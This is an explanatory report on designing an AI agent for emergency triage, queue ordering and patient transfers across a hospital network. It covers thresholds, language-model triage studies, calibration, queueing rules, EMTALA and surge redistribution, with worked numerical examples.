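Suppose 1% of the example network's 200,000 annual visits, or 2,000, involve a critical illness. This is a narrower group than under the Kaiser definition, which implies about 6,000 visits. The network can run the same model at either of two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 75% |
| Critically ill patients missed | 300 | 100 |
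| Patients falsely escalated | 19,800 | 49,500 |
| Share of flagged patients who are critically ill | 8% | 4% |

Lowering the threshold finds 200 more critically ill patients a year but falsely escalates 29,700 more people. That is about 149 false alarms for each extra patient found, or 81 more a day across the three hospitals. Some of the benefit would be lost in practice, because the critically ill patients would share level 2 with more than twice as many others as before.

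The weights in the agent's objective determine which threshold is better. Let M be the cost of missing a critically ill patient and F the cost of a false escalation. Escalating a patient whose risk is p costs (1 − p) × F on average, and leaving that patient in the ordinary queue costs p × M. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

In the network's formula, a serious harm counts 1,000 points. If one missed patient in five suffers serious harm as a result, M is 200. If a false escalation does 1 point of harm to other patients and staff, the threshold should be 1/201, or about 0.5%. The patients between the two thresholds in the table have an average risk of 0.67%, so the agent should flag them. If a false escalation does 2 points of harm, the threshold should be about 1%, and the agent should leave them in the ordinary queue. The harm from a false escalation could easily double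 on a busy evening, which is one reason staff should measure it instead of guessing.

Both columns also somewhat overstate how well a typical model performs. Drawing straight lines through the two points gives a curve with an AUC of 0.91, near the top of Ashour and El-Banna's prediction interval. A model with the average AUC would probably miss more patients, raise more false alarms, or both.

Comparing a model with conventional triage gives a more favourable trade-off than comparing two thresholds of one model. In Ashour and El-Banna's scenarios, AI-assisted triage missed 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and produced 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. In the example network, it would miss 240 to 760 fewer and produce 900 to 2,400 more false escalations a year. These figures are projections from assumed illness rates and chosen thresholds, not results observed in hospitals.

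### General language models

Staff can give a general language model the nurse's note and the ESI rules and ask it for a level, without first training it on local visits. Its main appeal is that it can use details that no one thought to turn into a variable.

The largest test, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), used 39,375 cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, dated June 2024 to July 2025. The researchers gave the cases to seven models of the 2025 generation, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek v3.1, and compared each answer with the ESI level a physician had assigned. Their main measure was weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It penalises large disagreements far more than small ones.

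DeepSeek agreed most closely with the physicians, with a kappa of 0.467 and the same urgency level in 59.4% of cases. The fast version of GPT-5 agreed least, with a kappa of 0.176. All seven models rated patients as more urgent, on average, than the physicians had. A model that did so could still make dangerous errors in individual cases. When asked whether patients needed admission, the fast GPT-5 identified fewer than a quarter of those the physicians had marked for admission.

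DeepSeek also gave unusable answers 9.6% of the time, such as naming a clinic that does not exist. At that rate, about 19,000 patients a year in the example network would not get a usable answer. Stricter software around the model could probably prevent many of these failures.

The test used one fixed prompt and untuned models, and some records lacked vital signs, so a purpose-built system might do better. But the test treated the physicians' urgency levels as correct, and physicians also make mistakes. Agreement with them does not show whether a model can identify the patients who later become critically ill.

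Newer models may perform better. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but only on 50 written urology cases.

The *Science* study of emergency diagnosis that Semafor reported is weak evidence about triage, because a correct diagnosis doesn't establish how urgent a patient is. "Asthma" may be the right diagnosis both for a patient who needs a new inhaler and for one who will stop breathing within the hour. Semafor also calls the model only "an OpenAI model", which leaves its age unclear.

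### Fixed on the first complaint

Most tests give the model a complete record, but a triage agent would have to work while information was still arriving. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues studied this difference in September 2026 in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, using six models from that year, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They count the *Science* study among the evaluations that used complete records.

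The test set had 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient, built from real hospital records, and 50 more that two emergency clinicians wrote. The models assigned an ESI level at five points in each conversation, starting after four turns, when the patient had stated the main complaint. With the complete record, the models' kappa ranged from 0.592 to 0.701. In the conversations, it was lower at all five points and barely improved from the first to the last.

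Srirag and colleagues then removed parts of the conversations to see what the models' answers depended on. Deleting the opening complaint changed the kappa by up to 0.21 at the first stop, and the effect lasted through later stops. Deleting later turns made almost no difference. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning did not remove this dependence on the opening complaint.

The models could still find the relevant facts, but they went wrong when using them to set the urgency level. Claude and GPT picked out more warning signs in the later turns for level 1 patients than for level 5 patients. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could measure, the typical probability of the correct level fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value as the conversation went on.

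The woman at Hospital C might begin the conversation with "my stomach hurts". If a model assigns level 3 at that point, her missed period and pulse of 120 should lead it to raise the urgency. All six models undertriaged level 1 patients at every stop.

Real conversations are messier than simulated ones, and no one knows whether the effect would be larger or smaller with live patients. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used real triage conversations from Korea, but only to study support for non-critical triage. The simulated conversations contained enough information for people to judge urgency. Three expert clinicians reached a kappa of at least 0.887 on 50 of them, while the best model reached 0.295 on the same 50.

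A network could reduce the risk by having the agent put all the facts into a single record whenever a new one arrives and assess that record afresh, instead of continuing a growing conversation. This is reasonable to try because the models did better on complete records, but Srirag and colleagues did not test this remedy.

### Language models tied to written rules

In another approach, the language model handles the conversation, while rules written by clinicians determine the steps. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2026 that researchers at the University of California San Diego had built such a system on 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. One component picks the flowchart that fits the patient's problem, age and sex. A second interprets each answer and finds the next step, and a third puts the clinical questions into everyday language.

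In more than 30,000 simulated interactions, the system picked the right flowchart about 84% of the time and followed the steps with over 99% accuracy. Averaging the two figures would be misleading, because following every step of the wrong flowchart can still give the wrong advice. With 84% accuracy in picking flowcharts, about 32,000 of the example network's 200,000 patients would start on the wrong one. Some would still get the right advice, because neighbouring flowcharts often include questions about the same warning signs. The difficult decision again comes at the start, when the software has to interpret the complaint. The researchers designed the system for people deciding at home whether to seek care, so the simulations do not show how it would perform at a hospital's front desk. The report does not name the underlying language model or say how old it is.

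In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong tested two setups of the same model, DeepSeek-V3 from late 2024, on 236 past visits to a Hong Kong hospital. One had only a prompt. The other first searched the local triage guideline and 3,000 of the hospital's cases from 2024, the year after the test visits, then added the most relevant passages to the prompt. Senior nurses who could not see the original triage decisions decided the correct triage level for each visit.

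With the guideline and cases, the model chose the correct level in 80.2% of visits, up from 54.2%. When levels were grouped into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, overtriage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%. Undertriage fell from four patients to three, too small a change to support any conclusion about safety.

Of 130 patients who later had a serious course, the version with the guideline identified 124 and the original triage nurses identified 117. This is the most encouraging result for language models, partly because it measures accuracy against what later happened to the patients. But it comes from one hospital, which also supplied the 3,000 cases that the model searched. Hospital C might have to build its own library of cases to get similar results.

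These results suggest that an agent should use a trained model to estimate risk and a language model tied to guidelines to look for details in the note that the trained model may have missed. The trained model gives a probability, which the hospital network can check and compare with a threshold. In the Thessaloniki and Srirag tests, the language models gave only an urgency level, so the researchers could not adjust a threshold. No study here has tested the two models together as a complete agent.

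### Calibration at each hospital

The threshold rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match how often patients become critically ill. Of 1,000 patients given a risk of 0.5%, about 5 should become critically ill. Ashour and El-Banna found that many studies reported calibration poorly or not at all.

Suppose the network trains its model mainly on patients from Hospital A. At Hospital C, where people travel further and arrive later in their illness, the model gives 5,000 patients a risk of 0.4%, which implies 20 critical illnesses, but 40 occur. Their true risk is 0.8%, above the 0.5% threshold, yet the agent leaves all of them in the ordinary queue. The model may still rank Hospital C's patients well, so its AUC would not reveal the error.

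Statisticians can usually correct this without training a new model. They compare predictions with outcomes at C and adjust the predictions with a short formula:

log-odds of corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of predicted risk

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The number a shifts all the risks up or down, and b spreads them out or moves them closer together. For these 5,000 patients, leaving b at 1 and setting a to 0.69 doubles the odds and raises a risk of 0.4% to about 0.8%.

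The correction needs enough outcomes to be reliable. If C receives 20,000 visits a year and 1% involve critical illness, it has about 200 such cases a year. That may be enough for the whole hospital but not for each age group or language. Ashour and El-Banna warn that poor calibration in one group can change the threshold the group effectively faces, even when the overall AUC is high. The network therefore has to check calibration separately for each group and pool data across hospitals where a group is small.

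Transfers within a network can also leave gaps in each hospital's records. If C sends its sickest patients to A, their operations and intensive care appear in A's records. Unless someone links the two sets of records, C's data will wrongly show that these patients needed no critical intervention. Calibrating the model on that data would lower the predicted risks at C, where they were already too low.

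### When the agent should abstain

Sometimes the agent should decline to give an urgency level and ask a nurse to assess the patient. The simplest reason is that an input is missing or implausible. An oxygen saturation of 9% in a patient who is chatting is probably a typing error, and the agent should not replace it with an average value.

The agent should also abstain for patients unlike those in its training data, such as children if it was trained on adults. Ashour and El-Banna found only two studies on predicting critical illness in children, too few to support a pooled estimate. The AUCs in those studies were between 0.85 and 0.99.

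An agent does not always need to abstain when its estimate is uncertain. If the threshold for escalation is 0.5%, an estimate of 5% to 25% is very vague but lies entirely above it, so the agent can escalate the patient. A range of 0.2% to 3% crosses the threshold, so the nurse's judgment could change the decision.

The network should set these rules outside the language model. In one experiment, Srirag and colleagues let the models choose at each stop whether to name an urgency level or wait for more of the conversation. Most models named a level after a quarter or half of the remaining turns, whereas the clinicians tended to wait longer and were far more often right. The network also can't safely rely on agreement between several models instead, because the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct levels.

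The agent must not leave a patient without an urgency level at the end of the queue. It could hold the patient at level 2 until a nurse arrives. If it didn't assign a level in 10% of visits, nurses would have to assess 20,000 such patients a year, about 55 a day across the three hospitals.

Abstention can also make the agent's results look better than they are. Suppose those 20,000 patients include 1,000 of the network's 2,000 critically ill patients. If the agent has a sensitivity of 95% on everyone else, it finds only 950 of the 2,000, and the safety of the other 1,050 depends on how quickly a nurse reaches them.

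## Ordering the queue within one hospital

When a doctor becomes free, the agent has to choose the next patient. Several patients often share an ESI level, and less urgent patients may have waited for hours. The agent could follow one of three rules. Researchers have studied these rules using queueing theory, simulations and records of how staff in Canadian emergency departments chose patients.

### Strict acuity order

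Under strict acuity order, the doctor next sees the patient with the most urgent level and, among patients at the same level, whoever arrived first. A level 2 patient who came in a minute ago goes ahead of a level 3 patient who has waited three hours. Staff can check the order at a glance, and the sickest patients stay at the front however many people with sprains arrive. But the least urgent patients can wait all day, and the rule ignores how long each treatment takes.

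### Harm per minute of waiting, divided by treatment time

Treatment time matters because everyone else waits while the doctor is busy. The c-mu rule takes account of it by giving each patient an index:

index = c / t

Under the cμ rule, the doctor takes the patient with the highest index c/t, where c is the harm done by each further minute of waiting and t is the expected treatment time in minutes. The rule gets its name because queueing theorists write the treatment rate, 1/t, as μ. In *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, Van Mieghem (1994) traces the rule to Smith, who suggested it for a fixed list of jobs, and to Cox and Smith, who extended it to jobs that arrive at random.

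Suppose two patients at Hospital B are waiting for one doctor. Waiting causes patient 1 harm at 0.010 units per minute and patient 2 at 0.004. Patient 1 needs 60 minutes of treatment and patient 2 needs 15. If the doctor sees patient 2 first, patient 1 waits 15 minutes, which causes 0.15 units of harm. If the doctor sees patient 1 first, patient 2 waits 60 minutes, which causes 0.24 units. The less urgent patient should therefore go first if the aim is to minimise total harm.

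The same comparison works in a longer queue, because swapping two neighbouring patients who are both already waiting doesn't change anyone else's wait. Saghafian, Hopp and colleagues use a swap of this kind to prove a related rule in *Complexity-Augmented Triage*. In their models and simulations, adding an early estimate of each patient's complexity to the usual urgency level reduced adverse events and shortened the average stay.

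The result depends on the estimate of treatment time. If patient 2 turns out to need more than 24 minutes, seeing patient 1 first would have been better, and by then the doctor can't easily stop. The rule can also keep patient 1 waiting indefinitely if another patient like patient 2 arrives every 15 minutes. This still minimises total harm as long as the harm rates stay constant, because treating patient 1 would put the doctor an hour behind. Four of the other patients would then be waiting at any time, together losing 0.016 units a minute, compared with 0.010 for patient 1. In practice, a patient who has waited four hours may well be losing more per minute than at the start, so the agent would have to keep updating c.

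Errors in the urgency levels also affect c. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) corrects for this by averaging the harm from delay over the true classes in each predicted class. If 10% of the patients the agent puts in patient 2's group belong in patient 1's, the group's average harm is 0.0046 units a minute instead of 0.004. The correction gives the whole group slightly more priority but doesn't identify the misclassified patients.

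### Adding a maximum wait

A limit on waiting can reverse the order. The Canadian triage scale sets targets for departments to see 95% of level 2 patients within 15 minutes and 90% of level 3 patients within 30. Suppose the network treats both times as hard limits, and that patient 1 is at level 2 and has already waited five minutes. Seeing patient 2 first would extend patient 1's wait to 20 minutes, so the agent has to send patient 1 in first and accept 0.09 units of extra harm.

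But if patient 2 is at level 3 and has just arrived, seeing patient 1 first makes patient 2 wait 60 minutes, 30 over the limit. Both orders now break a limit. An agent that then chooses the order with the smallest violation would see patient 2 first after all, because patient 1 would be only five minutes late. If the network instead gives each violation a fixed penalty, both orders receive the same penalty, and patient 2 again goes first.

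Van Mieghem's generalised c-mu rule handles limits less abruptly by letting c rise with the time a patient has waited. He proves that the rule is close to optimal when a system runs near full capacity, but it can react too late at more ordinary loads. *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of jobs that carry no penalty until a deadline passes, which the rule prioritises only once they are late.

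Li and colleagues' alternative replaces the current penalty for waiting with the penalty expected a little later. The average look-ahead is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the rate at which the doctor could treat patients of that class and λ is their arrival rate. If the doctor could treat four an hour and three arrive, the agent looks an hour ahead on average, and a patient with 30 minutes left before the limit already has 61% of the priority they would have after missing it. If only two arrive each hour, the figure is 37%. The rule did better than the existing ones in Li and colleagues' simulations, but it assumes a single server that can drop one job for another at any moment, which a doctor who has begun stitching a wound can't do.

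### Priority that grows with waiting

The third rule, accumulating priority, gives patients points for every minute they wait:

priority = b × minutes waited

The rate b depends on the patient's level. Suppose level 2 patients gain four points a minute, level 3 patients two and level 4 patients one. These rates match the Canadian targets, since a patient at any of the three levels reaches 60 points at the target wait for that level. A level 3 patient who has waited 50 minutes has 100 points and goes ahead of a level 2 patient who has waited 20 minutes and has 80. If no doctor is free for another ten minutes, both patients will have 120 points, and after that the level 2 patient will have more.

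Kleinrock proposed accumulating priority in 1964 for scheduling computer jobs. He showed that a manager can set the rates at which priority builds up to produce any chosen ratio between the average waits of different classes, within the range that strict priority allows. Hospital targets usually concern the share of patients seen in time, so Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins (2013), in *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue*, worked out the full distribution of waits. Bilodeau and Stanford (2020), in *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue*, showed how to choose the rates, and an initial delay before priority starts to build, to suit health-care targets. *Machine learning-based patient selection in an emergency department* (2022) sets a separate rate for each combination of triage grade and type of consultation. In *Accumulating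 priority queues versus pure priority queues for managing patients* (2019), accumulating priority did better than fixed priorities in simulations of emergency departments.

Its weakness appears when the department is nearly full. The table applies formulas used in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020) to one doctor whose treatments last 15 minutes on average. The high- and middle-urgency groups each need a third of the doctor's time, and the number of low-urgency patients varies. Patients in the three groups gain 3, 2 and 1 points a minute, respectively.

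| Average wait in minutes | Strict order, doctor 70% busy | Accumulating, 70% busy | Strict order, 95% busy | Accumulating, 95% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 16 | 29 | 21 | 170 |
| Middle urgency | 47 | 38 | 64 | 246 |
| Low urgency | 105 | 57 | 855 | 466 |

At 70%, accumulating priority nearly halves the longest average wait but makes the most urgent group wait 13 minutes longer. At 95%, the most urgent group waits almost three hours because so many low-urgency patients have waited long enough to overtake them. Under strict order at 95%, the most urgent group waits 21 minutes and the low-urgency group waits more than 14 hours.

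Oz and colleagues propose a mixture in which the lowest class always goes last and accumulated priority determines the order of the others. In one of their simulations, switching to strict order during a surge also brought the queues of urgent patients back down. They warn that it can be hard to tell over a short period whether demand is just below or just above capacity, so an agent that waits for proof of a surge could switch too late. Level 1 patients should stay outside the formula at any load, because someone who has stopped breathing needs treatment immediately.

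Human triage already resembles the third rule. In *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*, Ding, Park and colleagues studied more than 186,000 admissions to four emergency departments in the Vancouver area in 2013 and 2014. When patients at levels 2 and 3 were both waiting, staff chose a level 3 patient 57.1% of the time. Staff gave patients more priority the longer they waited, but this effect levelled off around the target time, and further waiting added little. An agent trained to copy these choices would probably do the same.

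Ding and colleagues found no strong evidence that staff took treatment time into account. But at another large Canadian hospital, *Who Is Next* found that middle- and low-acuity patients who later went home had waited less than patients at the same level who were later admitted. Staff may have favoured patients who would soon free a bed. Neither set of records shows which order would have been best for the patients.

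### Checking patients again while they wait

All three rules rely on urgency levels that can go out of date. Oz and colleagues note that hospitals often have no automatic way to move a patient up the queue when their condition gets worse, and may depend on patients to approach staff.

Several events should trigger a reassessment: a worrying vital sign, a new blood result, a report from the patient or a relative that the pain is worse, or a wait beyond the limit for the patient's level. An overdue measurement should also trigger one, since an unchanged record may only mean that nobody has checked the patient. Early warning scores such as NEWS2 combine heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, blood pressure and level of consciousness, so the agent needs fresh readings of all six.

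How often staff can take these readings matters more than how often the agent recalculates. Suppose 30 people are waiting at Hospital B and a full set of readings takes a nurse three minutes. Checking everyone once an hour would occupy one and a half nurses, and doing it every five minutes would occupy 18. The hospital would have to put wearable monitors on some patients and send nurses first to those whose triage level could plausibly change with a new reading.

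Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly upgrading a stable patient, and the errors are independent, 24 checks over two hours would upgrade 21% of stable patients. The agent should ask for a second reading before moving anyone ahead, unless the first is alarming.

### A simulated agent in an Indian outpatient department

Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026), in *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, tested continual reassessment in a simulation. They modelled a six-hour outpatient session at a district hospital in Jabalpur, with six specialists and 368 invented patients. Most outpatients are less urgent than patients in an emergency department. The agent rechecked the queue every five minutes and took account of past illnesses for the 120 patients who had records. Over 30 runs, Gupta and colleagues compared it with first come,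 first served and with fixed rules that set each patient's urgency once, at registration.

| Average wait in minutes | First come, first served | Fixed rules | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 36.1 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| High | 31.8 | 1.1 | 52.2 |
| Medium | 32.5 | 9.0 | 102.2 |
| Low | 33.8 | 86.0 | 142.4 |
| All patients | 33.1 | 41.7 | 77.0 |

With the agent, 94.2% of critical patients were seen within ten minutes, compared with 30.8% under first come, first served, a result emphasised in the paper's abstract. With fixed rules, all critical patients were seen in that time.

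The agent moved so many patients up that the groups in the table contain different people under the two systems. Under fixed rules, 13 patients were critical, 36 high, 158 medium and 161 low. Under the agent, there were about 25, 178, 115 and 50. Gupta and colleagues count about 111 upgraded patients, which equals the drop in the low group. But the top two groups grew by about 154 patients, which implies more upgrades. A patient whom the agent raised from low to high would typically have waited less than under fixed rules. But the 36 patients already rated high had waited about a minute under fixed rules, and under the agent they shared their priority with about 140 others.

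The average over all patients also nearly doubled. This may be partly because the simulation gives urgent patients longer consultations. If upgraded patients had these longer consultations too, the doctors would have had about 30% more work.

If the upgrades were right, the longer waits would be worth accepting, because fixed rules would have left about 12 critically ill patients per session in slower queues, where low-urgency patients waited 86 minutes on average. If the upgrades were wrong, the agent delayed the truly critical patients by more than six minutes for no benefit.

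The simulation cannot show which it was, because a random draw decided who deteriorated. At every check, a low-urgency patient had a 2% chance of getting worse, a medium one 3% and a high one 1.5%. The agent "detected" every deterioration that the draw produced, so it could neither miss one nor raise a false alarm, and there were no later outcomes to check its upgrades against. A low-urgency patient therefore had a 38% chance of being upgraded during a two-hour wait, compared with about 4% during a ten-minute wait. So longer queues produced more upgrades, which lengthened the waits of everyone who already had priority. Real patients can also get worse while waiting, but here the researchers chose the percentages that determined the size of the effect.

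The patient histories have a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues wrote these 120 cases to look mild while hiding something urgent, such as a headache in a man who had recently had a minor stroke. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet raised the urgency of 118 of them. The model can therefore recognise danger in cases written to contain it, but the test didn't measure how often it would also raise the urgency of an ordinary headache. The waiting times came from a simpler stand-in for the language model. With the five-minute checks switched off, the histories left the count of critical patients unchanged at 13.

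### When too many patients are urgent

Even correct upgrades weaken priority if there are enough of them. Under strict order, with one doctor who is 95% busy and treatments that average 15 minutes, the wait for the top group depends on its size:

average wait = 0.95 × 15 / (1 − share of the doctor's time that the top group needs)

If 13% of patients are in the top group, they wait about 16 minutes. At 55%, roughly the share that Gupta's agent rated critical or high, they wait 30 minutes, and at 90% they wait 98 minutes. If everyone is in the top group, the average wait is 285 minutes, the same as with no triage.

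Hu, Chan and Dong, in *Optimal Scheduling of Proactive Service with Customer Deterioration and Improvement*, analyse whether to treat at-risk patients before they become urgent. Suppose treatment takes 20 minutes now or 60 after a patient deteriorates. If 20% of flagged patients would deteriorate, waiting leads to an average of 12 minutes of work per patient, compared with 20 for treating everyone early. Early treatment saves work only if more than a third would deteriorate. Hu and colleagues assume that the other patients recover without treatment, but most emergency patients see a doctor anyway, so the case for early treatment is stronger in an emergency department. Even there, each early treatment delays someone who is already urgent, and when predictions are less accurate, more of those delays prevent no deterioration.

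A cap on upgrades would shorten the top group's wait, but it would make a patient's level depend on how crowded the department was. The agent could instead record the new level at once and, unless the signs are plainly dangerous, send a nurse for a brief check before moving the patient ahead of others. Within a level, it could order patients by the c-mu index, so that someone with a small predicted risk does not automatically get the same priority as someone whose blood pressure is falling. Nobody has tested this combination, and the checks would require staff. Gupta and colleagues want a senior nurse to confirm every critical or high rating before it affects the queue. In their simulation, that would mean about 203 confirmations in six hours, or one every 106 seconds.

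## Choosing the hospital for each patient

A patient near the back of the queue at Hospital C might see a doctor sooner at Hospital A, so a network's agent also has to decide where each patient should wait. The evidence on this choice comes from human-run transfer and command centres, interviews with the staff who arrange transfers, and computer simulations of past surges. None of it tests an agent that moves emergency patients by itself.

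### From capability to consent

The agent should first rule out every hospital that lacks something the patient needs, however short its queue. Marr, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *PARTNER*, interviewed staff at 12 US academic medical centres that send patients to partner hospitals. One interviewee said that the procedures a small partner can perform sometimes change from day to day, depending on which specialist is working. The agent therefore needs each hospital's duty roster as well as its list of services.

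The next factor is capacity. A bed counts only if there are staff for it, and *Systemic solutions to emergency department boarding* reports that the US had 674,000 staffed hospital beds after the pandemic, down from 802,000 before it. The count must also be recent. Suppose Hospital A has one free bed, which stays free for two hours on average. If someone is equally likely to take it at any moment, a bed that was free 30 minutes ago has a 78% chance of still being free. If staff count beds every 12 hours, the count is six hours old on average, and at that age the chance is 5%.

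Live data would not solve this completely, because another patient can take the bed during the journey. After 55 minutes, it would still be free only 63% of the time. The agent has to reserve the bed before the ambulance leaves, so hospital A keeps it empty for about an hour.

The third consideration is the journey, including the wait for an ambulance and the risk during transport as well as the driving time. One of Marr and colleagues' interviewees described patients who agreed to move because a partner hospital had a room ready in about two hours, and who then waited 12 hours for an ambulance. *Trends in Patient Transfers From Overall and Caseload-Strained US Hospitals* (Sarzynski, Mancera and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of patients with acute lung illness early in the pandemic, which found that few deteriorated during transport, and no more than before the pandemic. Doctors had chosen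 those patients for transfer, so the finding may not hold for patients an agent would choose.

The agent then has to estimate how the new arrival would affect patients already at the receiving hospital. Finally, someone has to ask the patient for consent, as ten of the 12 academic centres do for these transfers. Some patients refuse because they came for the hospital's reputation, while others are glad to be closer to home. The agent should give patients a realistic range for how long the whole journey will take, including the wait for an ambulance. It should also keep their place in the queue until they leave, so that those who refuse are no worse off.

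### The duty to stabilise

US law restricts transfers between hospitals. Under the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA), a hospital that takes part in Medicare and has an emergency department must examine anyone who comes there for care. If it finds an emergency condition, it must stabilise the patient before a transfer. A patient is stabilised when the condition is unlikely to get materially worse during the transfer or because of it.

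The law has two main exceptions, which let a hospital transfer an unstable patient who asks for it in writing or whose doctor certifies that the expected medical benefits outweigh the added risks. If no doctor is present, another qualified clinician may sign the certificate after consulting a doctor. The sending hospital must still give whatever treatment it can to reduce the risk, and the receiving hospital must have room and agree to take the patient. The patient must travel with their records, trained staff and suitable equipment.

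The woman with abdominal pain at Hospital C became unstable when her blood pressure fell, and C's surgical team was still hours away. C's staff would have to treat her as far as they could, for instance by giving blood, while they waited for A to agree to take her. An agent could prepare the paperwork, but a doctor would have to sign the certificate.

The certificate also has to rest on the benefits and risks to her, not on relief for C's crowded waiting room. To even out crowding, an agent therefore has to transfer patients who are stable or who ask to go.

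### A move that helps the patient and harms the network

Consider another patient at C, a stable man with a suspected gallbladder infection whom both hospitals can treat. The agent can compare his options with a version of the network's objective that leaves out money and waiting limits:

network harm = (his harm per minute × his minutes of waiting) + transport risk + harm from delaying others

Each minute of waiting adds 0.0002 to his chance of serious harm. He would wait 180 minutes at C. At A he would see a doctor after 90 minutes, including the journey, but his arrival would delay two patients there by 45 minutes each. Their risk rises at the same rate as his.

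| | Stay at C | Move to A |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from his wait | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| Transport risk | 0 | 0.005 |
| **His total** | **0.036** | **0.023** |
| Harm to two patients at A | 0 | 0.018 |
| **Network total** | **0.036** | **0.041** |

The move is good for him but bad for the network as a whole. He waits 90 minutes less and the patients at A wait a total of 90 minutes longer, so total waiting time doesn't change and the transport adds risk.

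Small changes can reverse the answer. If the patients at A were half as sensitive to delay, the harm to them would be 0.009, and moving him would be better, with a total of 0.032 compared with 0.036 for keeping him at C. Moving him would also be better if it let C's doctor see someone equally urgent 30 minutes sooner, which would save 0.006 and reduce the total to 0.035. The agent therefore has to count the effects on both queues. A late ambulance would weaken the case for moving him, because 65 extra minutes of waiting would cancel his own gain of 0.013.

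Transfers are usually easier to justify when the current hospital lacks a capability the patient needs. In the earlier calculation for the woman with abdominal pain, moving her to A was 29 points better than keeping her at C, but that left out A's other patients. If a serious harm counts as 1,000 points, the transfer is still better unless it raises those patients' combined risk of serious harm by more than 2.9 percentage points.

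Keeping the man at C exposes him to an extra 1.3 percentage points of risk to protect two strangers. A doctor at C would normally argue for whatever was best for him. But the patients at A have an equal claim to timely care, and they had no say in his transfer. His consent does not settle the conflict, because he can refuse a transfer that would help the network but cannot insist on one that would harm it. The board that sets the agent's weights should also decide how much risk the agent may let one patient bear to protect others.

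### Spreading patients during a surge

The same trade-off becomes much larger when hundreds of patients could move. *Optimal Resource and Demand Redistribution for Healthcare Systems Under Stress from COVID-19* (Parker, Sawczuk and colleagues, 2020) models what New York City's 11 public hospitals could have done between late March and the start of June 2020. It compares minimising overflow with balancing load across hospitals. Overflow is the number of patients above each hospital's bed count, summed over all hospitals and days. Load is a hospital's number of patients divided by its number of beds.

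| Plan | Patients moved | Highest load at any hospital | Overflow in patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 0 | 205% | 13,954 |
| Minimise overflow | 394 | 191% | 13,011 |
| Balance load | 1,065 | 160% | 13,560 |
| Balance load, with practical limits | 453 | 174% | 13,275 |

Balancing load takes more transfers than minimising overflow because it moves patients even when that doesn't reduce the total overflow. Suppose two hospitals have 100 beds each, with 130 patients in one and 110 in the other, so together they are 40 over capacity. Moving ten patients would leave each hospital 20 over, for the same total of 40. Those transfers don't help minimise overflow, but balancing load requires them. It would also move patients from a hospital at 60% of capacity to one at 40%, although neither is full.

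The last row of the table looks like the best compromise. Full balancing moves 612 more patients than this option and lowers the peak by another 14 points. If each journey carried the 0.5% risk from the example above, those extra moves would cause about three serious harms. The model counts only beds and patients, so its results can't show whether the lower peak would prevent more than three.

Transfers could do little to reduce New York's total overflow because the whole system was over capacity for a month. New Jersey's 75 hospitals always had enough beds in total, but not where patients needed them. Under Parker and colleagues' practical plan, moving 13% of COVID-19 patients cut New Jersey's overflow by 88%.

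Both results are upper limits because the model used past data, assumed how many beds hospitals could set aside for COVID-19, and gave one decision-maker full information and the power to make every hospital comply. A later model by some of the same researchers needed far fewer transfers. *Optimal Hospital Capacity Management During Demand Surges* (Parker, Ganjkhanloo and colleagues, 2024) reports that better allocation of beds within hospitals and 32 transfers over 63 days could have cut one system's need for surge beds by nearly 90%. That study was also retrospective, and its designers meant the software to advise managers, not replace them.

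People made such moves in the Amsterdam region, where a task force gave each of 11 hospitals a "fair share" of COVID-19 patients based on its size, catchment area and specialist role. A hospital with 25 patients and a share of 30 was due five more. Hospitals reported their numbers twice a day, and local coordinators updated the task force between counts.

*Patient coordination during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Amsterdam region* (Berkeveld, Rhebergen and colleagues, 2025) compares what happened with a simulation of the same demand without coordination. In the simulation, eight hospitals needed more than 100% of their intensive care capacity from January to April 2021. With coordination, they used between 77% and 88%. The region's academic hospital took on much of the load, using 92% of its capacity compared with 30% in the simulation. But 694 of the 1,213 transferred patients left the region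 and only 24 came in, so much of the relief came from beds elsewhere.

The results were weaker from August to November, when most transfers stayed inside the region. Three hospitals remained above 100% of capacity in intensive care, and coordination pushed a fourth from 99% to 105%. Parker and colleagues' practical plan forbids any transfer that would push a hospital over capacity or worsen an existing overflow. They expected hospitals to be unwilling to take part without this rule.

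### What transfer centres achieved

During the pandemic, some US states set up centres that collected bed data from independent hospitals and helped place patients. *Statewide Transfer Coordination and Patient Transfer Rates Among Hospitals During Occupancy Stress* (Richert, Diao and colleagues, 2025) studied 441,709 transfers in eight of these states. Opening a centre was associated with an immediate 35% rise in the transfer rate (95% confidence interval: 5% to 74%). Transfers then declined over time at average hospital crowding. About 40 weeks after the centres opened, transfers had begun to rise when hospitals became more crowded, which they had not done before.

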